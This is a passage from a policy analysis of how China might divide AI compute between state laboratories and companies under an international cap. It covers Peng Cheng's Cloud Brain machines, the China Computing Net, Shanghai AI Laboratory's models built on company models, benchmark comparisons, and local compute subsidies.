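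10^12 × 2.6 × 10^10 ÷ 86,400 seconds ÷ 0.3 ≈ 1.0 × 10^18 operations per second

That is about 1,000 PFLOPS, the capacity of Cloud Brain II. Ten trillion tokens a day would take 10,000 PFLOPS, as much as the part of Cloud Brain III reportedly in trial operation. The requirement could be much higher, since larger models need more arithmetic and chips often achieve less of their rated speed when serving users.

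DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot do not appear to publish how they divide their compute between training and serving. The split probably differs a lot among them, since Alibaba has a cloud business and shopping sites to run, while Liang told investors that DeepSeek was interested only in making its models more intelligent. This makes DeepSeek a strong candidate for research compute, but a poor example of a company succeeding because it follows its customers.

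How much this objection matters depends on what Beijing wants. If it wants to spread AI through the economy, serving users is a good use of compute. If it wants to reach the frontier, it would have to give companies a separate allowance for research and check that they did not use it for customers. Checking would be difficult because the same chips can do both jobs, and some training looks like serving, since a model can learn by producing many answers and having them graded.

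### Whether Beijing would protect companies

China's leaders have disciplined large technology companies before, even at a high economic cost. In November 2020 regulators halted the share listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate. In 2021 they fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan for abusing its market position, even though the company was a large employer.

*China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes Chinese AI policy since 2017 as a cycle between control and growth that follows how leaders see the country's technology and economy. They tend to give companies more room when they feel behind and to tighten control when they feel secure. A cap that left China behind the United States would probably make Beijing want its best companies to have as much compute as possible, but if the cap held both countries at a similar level, leaders might feel safe enough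 to put control first.

Even a government that wanted to help companies might not choose the ones closest to the frontier. Chan told the committee that Alibaba planned to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while start-ups lacked both chips and capital. If the government let companies keep the machines they already had, Alibaba would do much better than DeepSeek or Moonshot.

### From a shortage to a cap

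Companies that succeed in today's market might not do as well under a cap. Chinese companies are used to scarcity after years of American chip controls, but China's total stock of computing power kept growing during those years. Chan lists smuggled chips and computing centres abroad among the likely reasons that Chinese companies stayed close to their American rivals. An agreement with inspections could cut off both.

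Competition also leads to duplicated and failed training runs, and this waste would matter more under a fixed ceiling. Yet if the government picked a winner too early, it could lose the variety that produced DeepSeek. In *China's Techno-Industrial Strategy in the Xi Era*, DiPippo, Sine and Lenain (2026) warn of a similar danger in Chinese industrial policy more generally, where centralisation could suppress local experiments.

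Beijing could put companies first without closing its laboratories, and companies would gain little from taking the laboratories' machines. Even the finished Cloud Brain III, at 16,000 PFLOPS, would give four companies only 4,000 each. The companies would compete for compute mainly with each other and with the many other owners of China's data centres.

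## The case for treating state laboratories as shared facilities

Gao Wen, the director of Peng Cheng Laboratory, wants compute to work like a utility, with laboratories such as his running machines for others. The arguments for putting laboratories first and for putting companies first both assume instead that whoever holds a machine will use it. Under Gao's proposal, users would go online, pay and compute, and the machine's location would "not matter", he said in a remark that MERICS quotes. He was still making the comparison in July 2026, when he said using compute should be as convenient as using electricity. He was discussing China's own network, not an international cap, so applying his view to a cap is an inference.

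The government has also adopted the comparison. In April 2026 it put the computing network on the same footing as water, power, telecommunications, urban pipelines and logistics, according to Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026). The decision did not put Peng Cheng in charge of the network. Gao Wen also has an interest in the idea, because his laboratory would gain influence over machines it does not own.

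### Holding compute and using it

An organization holds compute if it owns or controls the chips, but others can use that compute by running jobs on them. Suppose that for 90 days Peng Cheng lent DeepSeek 6,000 of the 10,000 PFLOPS reportedly in trial operation on Cloud Brain III. The laboratory would still hold all 10,000 PFLOPS, but DeepSeek would have used 540,000 PFLOPS-days, enough for a training run of about 1.4 × 10^25 operations at 30% of rated speed.

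The loan would not affect a cap on China's total holdings, because the number of chips in the country would stay the same. A limit on the size of a single training run would apply to DeepSeek's model no matter who owned the machine.

The government could give a laboratory a large allowance of computing power and require the laboratory to lend most of it out. Companies would then care more about the laboratory's access rules than about who held the chips. Those rules would have to specify who may apply, who goes first, what users pay and who owns the models they train.

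Gao Wen has already worked out a similar arrangement for data. In the system on his slides, city governments would store their data at Peng Cheng, and outside developers would write a program using only samples of it. The program would run on the full data inside the laboratory. After a review, the developers could take away results such as a trained model's parameters, but never the data. On the slides, Gao describes this as trading the right to use something without trading ownership of it.

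### How the China Computing Net works

The China Computing Net, which the laboratory leads with Huawei, applies the idea to machines. It is supposed to connect AI computing centres, data-centre clusters and supercomputers across the country. Public descriptions give few engineering details, but *Computing Power Network* (2022), a survey of the field, covers the usual parts of such a system. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Nebula-I*, also describe an experiment that linked a cluster at the laboratory to one at Baidu. Together they suggest how a job would move through the network:

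1. Owners connect their centres, and each centre reports which chips it has and how busy they are.
2. A user opens an account and submits a job, consisting of code and data. In the Baidu experiment's design, each user gets separate computing, storage and network capacity.
3. Scheduling software sends the job to a suitable centre or splits it among several.
4. The job runs and the user collects the result. In a finished utility, the user would also get a bill.

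The easiest way to handle different chips is to send each job to a centre that can already run it. If a job spans two kinds of chip, engineers have to balance the chips' speeds. Xiang and colleagues put a small model on Nvidia chips and a larger one that learned from it on Ascend chips. After testing both clusters, they used eight Ascend chips for each Nvidia chip. The clusters also synchronised after every update so that neither got ahead.

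Gao Wen set out three stages for the network at a Shanghai forum on 18 July 2026, which his laboratory helped to organise, according to China Daily's *Computing power highlighted as new-generation infrastructure in AI era* (2026). A machine-translated report on the share-trading platform Webull gives the details:

| Stage | What happens | Progress or expected time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The network gathers information on the country's computing centres | 70% complete |
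| 2 | Closed groups of users run jobs across centres | About five years |
| 3 | The public can use the network and pay for it | Perhaps ten or twenty years |

In the remark that MERICS quotes, from 2024 or earlier, Gao Wen expected compute to be like electricity in "a few years". His timetable is now much longer. If an agreement took effect in the next few years, the network would probably be in its second stage, open to selected groups but not to every company that wanted compute.

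The first stage already covers a lot of hardware. Gao Wen said that 70% of the country's computing resources were in a real-time database that shows the National Data Administration how each centre is operating. Xinhua put China's AI computing capacity at 2,185 EFLOPS in June 2026. If the 70% refers to that total, the database covers about 1,530 EFLOPS, roughly 96 times the planned speed of Cloud Brain III.

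The national platform described earlier could schedule work on only 110,000 PFLOPS of the computing power it could see. CAICT found in January 2026 that computing power spread across different regions, owners and chip designs was still hard to find, move and use well. It listed the China Computing Net as one of several competing efforts, along with networks run by telecoms operators, local governments and the supercomputing centres.

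Peng Cheng Laboratory does not appear to have published how many users its network has. Xinhua reports that a national computing service platform has more than 10,000 business users and over 200 providers, but does not link that platform to Peng Cheng.

It is also unclear who pays now. Gao Wen expects users to pay eventually, but billing is not planned until the third stage. Until then, the centres' owners presumably cover their own costs or charge users under separate agreements.

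### Huawei's PanGu

PanGu-α, a Chinese language model from 2021, is the best-known example of a company benefiting from the laboratory's compute. Its developers trained versions with up to 200 billion parameters on 2,048 Ascend chips, half the number in Cloud Brain II.

It is hard to tell whose project the PanGu-α model was. *PanGu-α* (Zeng, Ren and colleagues, 2021) does not name the organisation that proposed it, and acknowledges support from Huawei, Peking University and Peng Cheng Laboratory. Gao Wen's slides present it as one of the laboratory's own models, under the name Peng Cheng PanGu. MERICS describes it as a Huawei model that the laboratory's infrastructure helped to develop.

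Accounts of who received the model also conflict. In 2021 the team was still looking for a way to give research institutes and companies access. Gao Wen's slides mark both the 200-billion and the 13-billion-parameter versions as open, but *Psy-LLM* (2023), a study of language models for psychological support, lists the largest version as not open source. Most likely, outsiders could download the smaller versions while the partners kept the largest.

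These sources don't establish who could sell PanGu-α. Huawei still gained from the work, because the team added its methods for splitting a model among thousands of chips to MindSpore, Huawei's AI software, where other users could also use them. Later developers kept the PanGu name and Ascend chips for the two smaller models described in *PanGu-π* (2023).

### Baidu's joint training

The experiment with Baidu produced ERNIE-M Extra, a multilingual model with 550 million parameters. Twelve of the 18 authors worked at Baidu and five at Peng Cheng. The team used Baidu's AI software and started from Baidu's earlier ERNIE-M models. Baidu is therefore more likely than Peng Cheng to have proposed the experiment, although Xiang and colleagues do not say who did.

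Both partners produced the model, so both presumably had access to it. The paper does not set out commercial rights. Baidu was better placed to sell the model because it extended Baidu's own product line and the company already had customers.

PanGu and ERNIE-M Extra support Gao Wen's claim that a company can benefit from a state laboratory's compute. They are weaker evidence that the laboratory can serve as a neutral utility, because Huawei and Baidu were research partners of the laboratory. Neither case shows that a company without that relationship, such as Moonshot, could apply to use the same machine and keep its model private.

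The 2026 prize for Cloud Brain II does not fill that gap. The *Shenzhen Special Zone Daily* names iFlytek's Spark and China Mobile's Jiutian among the models the project supported, but both companies have their own large Ascend clusters and may never have used the laboratory's machine.

### The missing terms for Cloud Brain III

Cloud Brain III would be the most important test because it is large enough for serious training runs. The 睿思网 report on its trial operation gives no prices, application process or rules on who keeps a model, and no outside company has publicly described a training run on the machine.

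The laboratory's record with Cloud Brain II is only limited evidence of how it would share computing power with companies. It set aside about 310 chips for a software competition, or one for every 16 entrants. That is useful for teaching developers, but a company building a frontier model would need thousands of chips to itself for weeks. Under a cap, the government would need to publish terms for that kind of use before companies could count part of the laboratory's allowance as their own.

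### Large runs need one large cluster

A pool of scattered centres cannot replace a large cluster for training a frontier model. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology set a 2026 goal of training steadily on 10,000 chips for at least 30 days, with at least 95% of that time spent on useful work. A 30-day run could therefore lose at most a day and a half to failures and restarts. Long-distance links between centres would add more possible causes of failure.

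Distance also slows the exchange of results. Huanqiu reports that data takes up to about 20 milliseconds to travel between China's eight national computing hubs. According to Gao Wen's slides, the delay inside Cloud Brain II is 2 microseconds, about one ten-thousandth of that maximum.

The amount of data that a link can carry matters even more. The lines in the Baidu experiment carried at most 170 megabits per second. Sending one full copy of DeepSeek's V4-Flash in 16-bit form would have taken:

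568 × 10^9 bytes × 8 ÷ (170 × 10^6 bits per second) ≈ 26,700 seconds

That transfer would take more than seven hours, and a training run that shared full updates would need many of them. One server in Cloud Brain II, with its two 100-gigabit links, could send the same copy in about 23 seconds. Xiang and colleagues avoided the problem with a design in which the two sides mostly exchanged short lists of numbers representing words. Their model was also only about one five-hundredth the size of V4-Flash.

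Faster network connections would help companies combine computing power from different providers. Fang Lei of the computing provider Jiuzhang told the China Securities Journal in June 2026 that a company building foundation models could already buy compute from two providers and use it together over a fast private network. But he thought the company should combine the compute itself, because it cares most about the cost. If he is right, companies need good connections and a market for compute more than they need a laboratory to decide where their jobs run.

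Gao Wen's supporters could reply that a shared facility can be a single machine that users take in turns. Cloud Brain III could host about four 90-day runs a year, and the network could send smaller jobs elsewhere to keep the large machine free for work that needs it. This answers the technical problem well, but four runs a year would not be enough for Peng Cheng, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and other developers. The laboratory would have to choose among them, which would be much more like industrial policy than like selling electricity.

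Jing, Zhang and Li (2026) also conclude in *国内外算力网与电力网、通信网建设及运营模式比较研究* that a computing network cannot fully copy the power grid, partly because computing standards have not converged. An electricity customer does not need to know which power station is running, but a developer whose code runs only on Nvidia chips needs to know which chips are available.

Sharing could save compute on ordinary jobs. A Sugon executive said in July 2026 that scheduling across centres had raised use of the separate national supercomputing network from under 50% to full capacity. Sugon sells the equipment, so the figure may overstate the gain. Even part of that gain would be valuable under a cap, because it would need no new chips.

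### Trade secrets

A company would also have to trust the machine's owner with its code, its data and a half-trained model. Peng Cheng answers to governments that fund other developers, and works closely with Huawei, which makes its own models. Companies that do business abroad might avoid a laboratory on the Entity List.

Xiang and colleagues warned that even a small part of the updates passing between clusters could reveal training data. To reduce that risk, their design kept the computing servers off the public internet, encrypted traffic between sites, gave each user a separate account and checked code and operations for unauthorised access.

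These measures protect users from outsiders and from one another, but not necessarily from the operator. An audit of a company's code could expose its secrets. Gao Wen's data system has a similar weakness, because it protects the data's owner by requiring anyone who uses the data to run their program on the laboratory's platform and submit the results for review.

The objection that companies would not trust a state laboratory with their work is weaker for those that publish their models, such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, though they may still want to hide their training data and unfinished ideas. Many companies already rent machines from other owners, so they can accept some risk. A company that lost its own chips under a cap might well accept Peng Cheng's terms because it had no alternative, even if it did not trust the laboratory.

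Persuading companies to lend their own machines would be harder. MERICS notes that Beijing's city government expected capable companies to share compute and other resources, but doubts whether they would put competition aside. Tencent would also have little compute to spare for a pool. It spent less than planned in 2025 because it could not buy enough chips, and Tang Daosheng, who runs its cloud business, said in 2026 that it was still short of compute.

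### Who used the allowance

Shared machines would also make it harder to tell who had used China's allowance. In the DeepSeek loan example, an account based only on holdings would record nothing for the company and make the laboratory look like a very large user. Attributing the same 6,000 PFLOPS to both would count it twice.

The government could keep two ledgers, one of the chips each organisation holds and one of the PFLOPS-days each user consumes. Gao Wen's database could supply much of the first. The second would require records of individual jobs, which a network with separate user accounts could keep. A database that shows only whether a centre is busy would not be enough, because a laboratory could lend its machine to a favoured company without anyone outside noticing.

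Computing power is harder to attribute in joint projects. The run across two clusters used eight Nvidia V100 chips, presumably Baidu's, and 64 of Peng Cheng's Ascend chips. Gao Wen's slides list the Ascend 910 as twice as fast as the V100, so Baidu supplied about 1 PFLOPS and Peng Cheng about 16.4. Counting each chip toward its owner's total would assign 94% of the run to Peng Cheng, although the model belonged to Baidu's ERNIE family.

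Counting a run against the allowance of whoever keeps the model would be fairer, but PanGu shows that ownership can be unclear. The partners would have to agree on who owned the model, and whose allowance would be used, before the laboratory started the run.

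## Whether state laboratories can turn compute into frontier models

The arguments for laboratories, companies and shared facilities differ first on whether a state-backed laboratory could use a large allowance of compute as well as a company. If it could, China would lose little ground at the frontier by putting laboratories first. The record is mixed. Shanghai AI Laboratory now releases models that score close to those of DeepSeek and Alibaba, but it makes them by further training existing models from Alibaba and Zhipu, so companies still do the most expensive part of the training.

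### The large models of 2021 to 2023

State-backed laboratories once led China in model size. In June 2021 BAAI announced WuDao 2.0, which had 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3. BAAI reported that the model matched or beat the best published results on nine benchmarks. WuDao 2.0 was a mixture of experts and used only some of its parameters for each token, so it needed less compute than a model of the same size that used all of them.

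PanGu-α, released in 2021, had 200 billion parameters, slightly more than GPT-3. It worked mainly in Chinese, so the two are hard to compare. In 2023 Peng Cheng Laboratory used Cloud Brain II to train PengCheng Mind, another model of the same size. By then OpenAI had released GPT-4, and PengCheng Mind did not become one of China's leading models.

Shanghai AI Laboratory came closer that year with InternLM, developed with the company SenseTime. The model had 104 billion parameters and was trained on 1.6 trillion tokens, according to *InternLM*. The Decoder's *With "InternLM", China enters the race for large language models* reported that it clearly outperformed ChatGPT on Chinese-language tasks but trailed GPT-4 on C-Eval, a Chinese-language benchmark. So a state-backed laboratory with a company partner could train a large model from scratch and approach the frontier.

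### Building on Qwen and GLM

The laboratory took a different route with Intern-S1 in 2025, starting from Alibaba's Qwen3-235B instead of training a large model from scratch. It added a six-billion-parameter component for reading images and trained the result on another five trillion tokens, more than half of them from scientific material. *Intern-S1* (2025) explains that starting from existing open models made better use of the laboratory's compute and let it concentrate on science.

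The team put much of its work into finding good data. Only about 2% of the web pages it collected belonged to the scientific fields it wanted, and its filters raised that to about 50%. It also extracted text from scientific PDFs, using a fast program for most pages and a model about 20 times slower for the few with many equations and symbols. The team then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, on more than 1,000 kinds of task.

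Intern-S1-Pro followed on 4 February 2026. The laboratory made it by expanding the set of experts in Intern-S1, so it also descends from Qwen3. It has a trillion parameters divided among 512 experts and uses eight experts, or about 22 billion parameters, at a time, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government. The laboratory trained it on six trillion tokens of text and images.

A model with that many experts is hard to train efficiently because some chips can get far more work than others. The team divided the experts into eight groups, put each group on its own chip, and made the model use one expert from each group, so that every chip handled the same number of tokens. According to *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026), the new model was four times the size of Intern-S1, but training was only about 20% less efficient.

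The laboratory has since released several more models, and most of them probably started from a company's model too.

| Model | Date | Total parameters | Starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intern-S1 | 2025 | 241 billion | Alibaba's Qwen3-235B |
| Intern-S1-Pro | February 2026 | 1 trillion | Intern-S1 |
| Intern-S2-Preview, small version | 2026 | 36 billion | Alibaba's Qwen3.5 |
| Intern-S2-Preview-397B | August 2026 | 397 billion | Probably Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B |
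| Atria Dawn Preview | September 2026 | 753 billion | Possibly Zhipu's GLM-5.2 |
| Sage S2.1 Flash | November 2026 | 320 billion | Zhipu's GLM-5.3-Flash |

Two of these origins are inferences. vLLM's *Intern-S2-Preview*, a guide to running the small version, says the laboratory continued training that version from Qwen3.5, and the large version has the same number of parameters as Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B. Shanghai AI Laboratory's model page lists Atria Dawn Preview at 753 billion parameters, the same number that *GLM-5.2-FP8* gives for Zhipu's model. Two developers are unlikely to independently choose exactly that size, but the match doesn't prove that one model came from the other.

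The laboratory probably trained Intern-S1 on Nvidia chips. Its training software included FlashAttention-3 and other code written for features of Nvidia's Hopper chips. The model page also offers a version of Atria Dawn for Huawei's Ascend chips. That version uses 8-bit numbers to make the finished model cheaper to run, so it is weak evidence of which chips the laboratory used for training.

Zhejiang Lab has also built on company models, releasing versions of GeoGPT, its assistant for earth scientists, based on Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. BAAI has competed less directly with the companies' chat and coding models. Its Emu3.5, released in October 2025, has 34 billion parameters and was trained to predict both images and text on more than ten trillion tokens, most of them from internet videos. This fits BAAI's move towards world models.

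### How much training the laboratory did itself

The rule of six operations per active parameter for each token gives a rough figure for the laboratory's own training. Two of the six are the multiplication and addition that the model needs to make a prediction. The other four go into working out how to correct the parameter afterwards. Intern-S1 has 28 billion active parameters, so its further training took about:

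6 × 28 billion × 5 trillion ≈ 8.4 × 10^23 operations

This figure is probably a little high, because six billion of the active parameters belong to the image component, which the long text-only stage did not need. Counting only the other 22 billion would give a total of 6.6 × 10^23. Neither figure includes reinforcement learning or the experiments that came before the main run.

DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba have published the same two numbers for some of their models, which allows a comparison:

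| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM (2023) | 104 billion | 1.6 trillion | 1.0 × 10^24 |
| Intern-S1 (2025) | 28 billion | 5 trillion | 0.84 × 10^24 |
| Intern-S1-Pro (2026) | 22 billion | 6 trillion | 0.79 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 |
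| Qwen3-235B (2025) | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 4.8 × 10^24 |

The laboratory built Intern-S1 on Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, using about 18% as much compute as Alibaba had used to train that model. Including Alibaba's training, Intern-S1 took about 5.6 × 10^24 operations, more than DeepSeek-V3 or Kimi K2. Its good results therefore don't show that the laboratory gets more out of each chip than companies do.

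The laboratory's main runs also did not grow between InternLM and Intern-S1-Pro, while companies' runs grew a lot. The company models in the table are from 2024 and 2025, and their successors probably took more compute. A laboratory training a leading model from scratch in late 2026 would need considerably more compute than DeepSeek-V3 did.

BAAI's Emu3.5 is a partial exception. By the same rule, training it took at least 2.0 × 10^24 operations, about two-thirds as many as Kimi K2. So at least one state-backed laboratory has carried out a training run nearly as large as a company's, though for a different kind of model.

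### Results on science tests

Shanghai AI Laboratory's models do best on specialised science. In the laboratory's own tests, Intern-S1-Pro scored higher than Moonshot's Kimi-K2.5 on eight of nine science benchmarks. *Intern-S2-Preview* (Bai, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compares the later 397-billion-parameter model with newer company models. The table gives some of the results, and higher scores are better.

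| Test | Intern-S2-Preview | Qwen3.5 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Kimi-K2.7-Code | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology-Instructions (DNA, RNA and protein sequences) | 56.9 | 4.5 | 9.1 | 7.7 | 6.3 |
| SciReasoner (questions across the sciences) | 64.0 | 45.0 | 51.1 | 51.7 | 51.5 |
| SciCode (programs for research problems) | 49.1 | 46.4 | 47.5 | 43.5 | 52.0 |
| ResearchClawBench (research from data to report) | 18.4 | 15.9 | 13.7 | 15.4 | 23.4 |
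| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge and reasoning) | 89.8 | 87.8 | 86.9 | 87.1 | 87.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 67.4 | 51.3 | 64.0 | 66.3 | 77.9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 61.6 | 43.6 | 55.4 | 57.6 | 62.1 |

Differences in training make the huge lead in biology less impressive. When the laboratory compared Intern-S1-Pro with a specialised biology model, it trained both on the dataset behind the Biology-Instructions benchmark. A general company model had probably not been trained on these tasks. The test for generating crystal structures, where Intern-S2-Preview scored 67.9 and no rival reached 17, has a similar problem, because it is one of the laboratory's internal tests and comes with 27,136 training examples.

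This still shows that the laboratory can teach a general model a scientific skill that companies have neglected, and the skill is useful to chemists however the model acquired it. But this result isn't good evidence of better scientific reasoning in general. On SciCode and ResearchClawBench, which are closer to everyday research, the laboratory led Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot by only a few points, and Zhipu's GLM-5.2 scored higher than all of them.

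Comparisons on SciReasoner can depend heavily on how the test is run. In March 2026 the laboratory reported 55.5 for Intern-S1-Pro and 13.6 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, a lead of about 42 points. In August it reported 64.0 for Intern-S2-Preview and 61.2 for GPT-5.5, a lead of less than three. Google's, Alibaba's and Moonshot's models also gained more than 30 points between the two reports, and they are unlikely to have all improved that much at the same time on the same test. In the March results, models answered without extended reasoning, which may have held the rivals back.

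Two results also suggest that a laboratory could make useful science models with a fairly small allowance of compute. InternLM's *Intern-S2-Preview* reports that the small version of the model performs about as well as the trillion-parameter Intern-S1-Pro on several core science tasks. The small version has about three billion active parameters, so it needs roughly one-seventh as much arithmetic per token as the larger model. Bai and colleagues left the 397-billion-parameter model unchanged and attached a separate four-billion-parameter model trained on biology, and the average biology score rose from 56.9 to 60.3.

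### Results on general tests

The laboratory's model now performs close to the Chinese companies' models on general tests. Intern-S2-Preview scored higher than DeepSeek-V4-Pro on eight of the nine general tests with results for both, and higher than Kimi-K2.7-Code on eight of eleven, but it beat GLM-5.2 on only two of nine. It scored 18 points higher on SWE-Bench Pro and 16 points higher on Terminal-Bench than Qwen3.5, its probable starting point.

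The newest evidence is the *Sage S2.1 Flash Technical Report* (2026), published in November, which covers 33 tests of coding, office work, research, web search and computer use. Sage S2.1 Flash beat DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on 14 of the 30 tests for which both have scores, and DeepSeek won the other 16. Sage also beat Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max on 15 of 29. DeepSeek did better at web search and most software engineering, while Sage was stronger at several office tasks. Overall, the three models appear to be about level.

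Most of that performance came from the starting model, Zhipu's GLM-5.3-Flash. Sage beat it on 32 of the 33 tests, but the median gain was only 3.8 points. On Terminal-Bench, for example, the laboratory's training raised the score from 84.3 to 87.9.

The team also compared how the two models worked on 48 tasks. In one, both found the correct network of causes and effects in a dataset, but GLM-5.3-Flash, unlike Sage, reversed the links when it saved the answer. In another, both worked out which advertisements to pause, but only Sage read the notes and left an exempt one running. In these cases the laboratory's training seems to have made the model more careful at the end of a task. But Sage also produced a weekly report whose totals did not agree.

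All these comparisons come from the laboratory, which chose the tests and often ran its rivals' models. Its training tasks also resembled some of the tests. For office work, the team chose new training material based on where models failed on existing benchmarks. That is a sensible way to improve a model, but it can raise benchmark scores more than performance on unfamiliar work. An independent index that included all these models would be better evidence than the laboratory's tables.

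The strongest American models in the November report remain ahead on several demanding tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 89.9 on SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 60.6 for Sage, and 81.8 to Sage's 69.3 on a test of operating a desktop computer. The two are almost level on Terminal-Bench. Published scores can come from different test settings, but that probably doesn't explain all of the 29-point gap on SWE-Bench Pro. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-Max are also far behind on that test, at 61.8 and 65.3, so the gap is more between China and the United States than between state laboratories and companies.

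### Less compute, different aims or lost staff

The laboratories' finished models are thus close to those of Chinese companies. The remaining difference is that the companies train large general models from scratch, while Shanghai AI Laboratory has built its large models on the companies' models since 2025. It may do this because it is short of compute, has a different purpose or has lost staff, and a cap would have different consequences in each case.

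The best evidence for a shortage of compute is that the Intern-S1 team started from Qwen3 partly to save compute. Its main training run was less than a fifth the size of Alibaba's. If the shortage is the main reason it built on Qwen3, a larger allowance should lead to larger models trained from scratch. But a laboratory with plenty of chips might also start from Qwen3, because repeating Alibaba's work would be wasteful when the result is free.

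Different aims explain the results up to early 2026 quite well. Intern-S1-Pro was strongest in the areas the laboratory cared about most. It was weaker than Kimi-K2.5 at mathematics and coding but did better on some tests of agents and images. A laboratory that could not train good models would have been unlikely to produce this pattern.

The explanation fits the later models less well. Sage can read molecules and spectra, but its 33 tests mainly cover coding, office work and other general tasks, with no separate category for science. The laboratory's stated aims are also those of a frontier company. The team says its longer-term goal is to speed up AI research and move towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones, and the laboratory's Atria Dawn paper is subtitled *The Dawn of Agentic Superintelligence*.

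When the laboratory turned to general tasks, it quickly matched DeepSeek and Alibaba on its own tests, so its earlier weakness at those tasks was probably due in part to its priorities. The shift also weakens the argument that state laboratories deserve compute because they do work that companies neglect, since many companies already build coding and office agents.

The comparison is confounded because the laboratory changed its starting model at the same time. GLM-5.3-Flash was already a strong agent when the laboratory began working on it. The comparison therefore shows that the laboratory can improve a very good model, which is a narrower skill than creating one.

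Staff losses are easiest to see at BAAI, but even there the evidence is unclear. Yang Zhilin worked on the WuDao project and later founded Moonshot. Tang Jie is a weaker example, because he co-founded Zhipu in 2019, before WuDao began, so the company did not result from his leaving BAAI. BAAI has since largely left large language models to companies like theirs. It may have changed direction because it lost researchers or because it decided that companies had the field covered, and the order of events fits both explanations.

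New-type R&D institutions are free to set pay, but they would still struggle to match the value of a founder's stake in a successful start-up. One or two famous careers are weak evidence of how many people the laboratories have lost. Such departures may also be a sign of success, if the government's purpose was to create an industry.

Shanghai AI Laboratory still seems to have the people it needs, since its team has done two things that weak engineers would have had trouble with. Before training Intern-S1, the team predicted a final loss (a measure of the model's prediction errors) of about 1.16. The actual loss was between 1.17 and 1.18, and the long text-training stage had no sudden jumps in error. The team then made reinforcement learning work on a trillion-parameter model while storing its expert sub-networks in 8-bit numbers.

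The laboratory also draws on researchers from other institutions. Sage's technical report lists seven partners, including Peking University, Fudan University and two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and both of its contact addresses are at Fudan. These partnerships might make the laboratory less vulnerable when individual researchers leave, but they don't show that it could keep a training run going for months on tens of thousands of chips, the skill companies have practised most.

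The evidence points more to compute and priorities than to a lack of ability, at least in Shanghai. Staff losses are a more serious possibility at BAAI. Peng Cheng is harder to judge because its best-known language models are from 2021 and 2023, before the current generation of company models.

Cloud Brain III could provide a much better test. At 30% of its rated speed, the part reportedly in trial operation could repeat the main training run of DeepSeek-V3 in about 13 days:

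3.3 × 10^24 ÷ (10^19 × 0.3) ≈ 1.1 million seconds

The preparatory experiments would add to this, possibly several times over, but the machine is large enough. If Peng Cheng used it to train a general model from scratch and came close to the best company models trained with similar compute, hardware had probably been the main obstacle. If it tried and fell well short, the problem would more likely be people or organisation. If it kept the machine for science and outside users, that would suggest it had other priorities.

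### What the dependence on companies means under a cap

The current arrangement is efficient because Alibaba or Zhipu pays for the first and largest round of training, and the laboratory then adds scientific skills or better agent behaviour for much less. Under a cap, a laboratory that worked this way would need only a moderate allowance of computing power and would have little reason to take chips from the companies it depends on. If a rule prevented Alibaba and Zhipu from training new models, the laboratory would eventually have no good ones to build on.

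This dependence is also a risk for the laboratories, because companies release their models when it suits them and could stop. Scarcer compute might give them a reason, since a company with enough compute for only one large training run a year might not want to share the result with rivals. The laboratories would then have to use older models or do the first round of training themselves. Having to do that training would give them a stronger claim to a large compute allowance than their present record does, but the need would arise when companies were most reluctant to give up chips.

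Giving extra compute to companies that agree to publish their models would reduce this risk, and it would probably cost less than training a second set of general models in state laboratories. But it would leave China with fewer independent teams that know how to train a frontier model from scratch. The government could guard against that by letting one state laboratory do an occasional large training run, even if the resulting model was no better than a company's.

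## How scarce compute has been shared out so far

A laboratory that could train a frontier model would still need the government to let it have the chips. Compute in China has been scarce, to varying degrees, since the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to the country in October 2022, and this period provides some evidence of how Chinese authorities act during a shortage. They have built machines for state-backed laboratories and also paid part of companies' computing bills. They never had to take much compute from one group to supply the other, so their behaviour does not show which group they would choose under a cap. A few decisions since late 2025 come closer to such a choice, but they do not consistently favour either group.

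### How the shortage differs from a cap

The most important difference from a capped system is that supply kept growing. By the official count, China's AI computing power rose by 37% in the first half of 2026, assuming the counting method stayed the same. At that rate, the government can give a laboratory a new cluster while companies also get more computing power than they had before, which would be impossible under a binding cap on total holdings.

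No inspector counted the chips. A company could use smuggled chips, or rent chips in Malaysia, without reducing what was left for a laboratory in Shenzhen. Anyone negotiating a cap would have to decide whether chips a Chinese company rents abroad count as China's.

The American controls also left Beijing free to make more chips of its own, whereas a cap on total PFLOPS would count Ascend chips as well as Nvidia ones. Much of what Chinese officials did after 2022 aimed to replace American chips, so it is much better evidence of their wish for independence than of who they think should have compute.

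The shortage was mild at first. Singer and Sheehan write that the 2022 controls had only a modest effect because Chinese buyers had stockpiled chips and Nvidia designed new ones that complied with the rules. The first two years are therefore weak evidence of what Beijing would do under real pressure. Decisions from November 2025 on are better evidence, because by then the government was intervening in how a Chinese factory divided its output of advanced chips.

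### Subsidies and vouchers

Beijing's city government has paid out more than 7 billion yuan in computing subsidies since 2023, according to CGTN. The money went to nearly 100 companies and cut their computing costs by more than 15%. That averages about 70 million yuan per company over roughly three years. If 7 billion yuan paid for a saving of 15%, the companies' full bills came to about 47 billion yuan:

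7 billion ÷ 0.15 ≈ 47 billion

So the companies still paid most of the cost. The city official who announced the figures mentioned only companies as recipients and did not say how much went to large companies and how much to start-ups.

Several other local governments issue compute vouchers (算力券), which cover part of the price of computing services. MERICS's *Artificial Intelligence*, an overview of the Chinese industry, puts the support at 1 to 10 million yuan a year for each organisation, and at 10–30% of a single purchase on average. At the top of both ranges, 10 million yuan of support would cover 30% of a purchase of about 33 million yuan.

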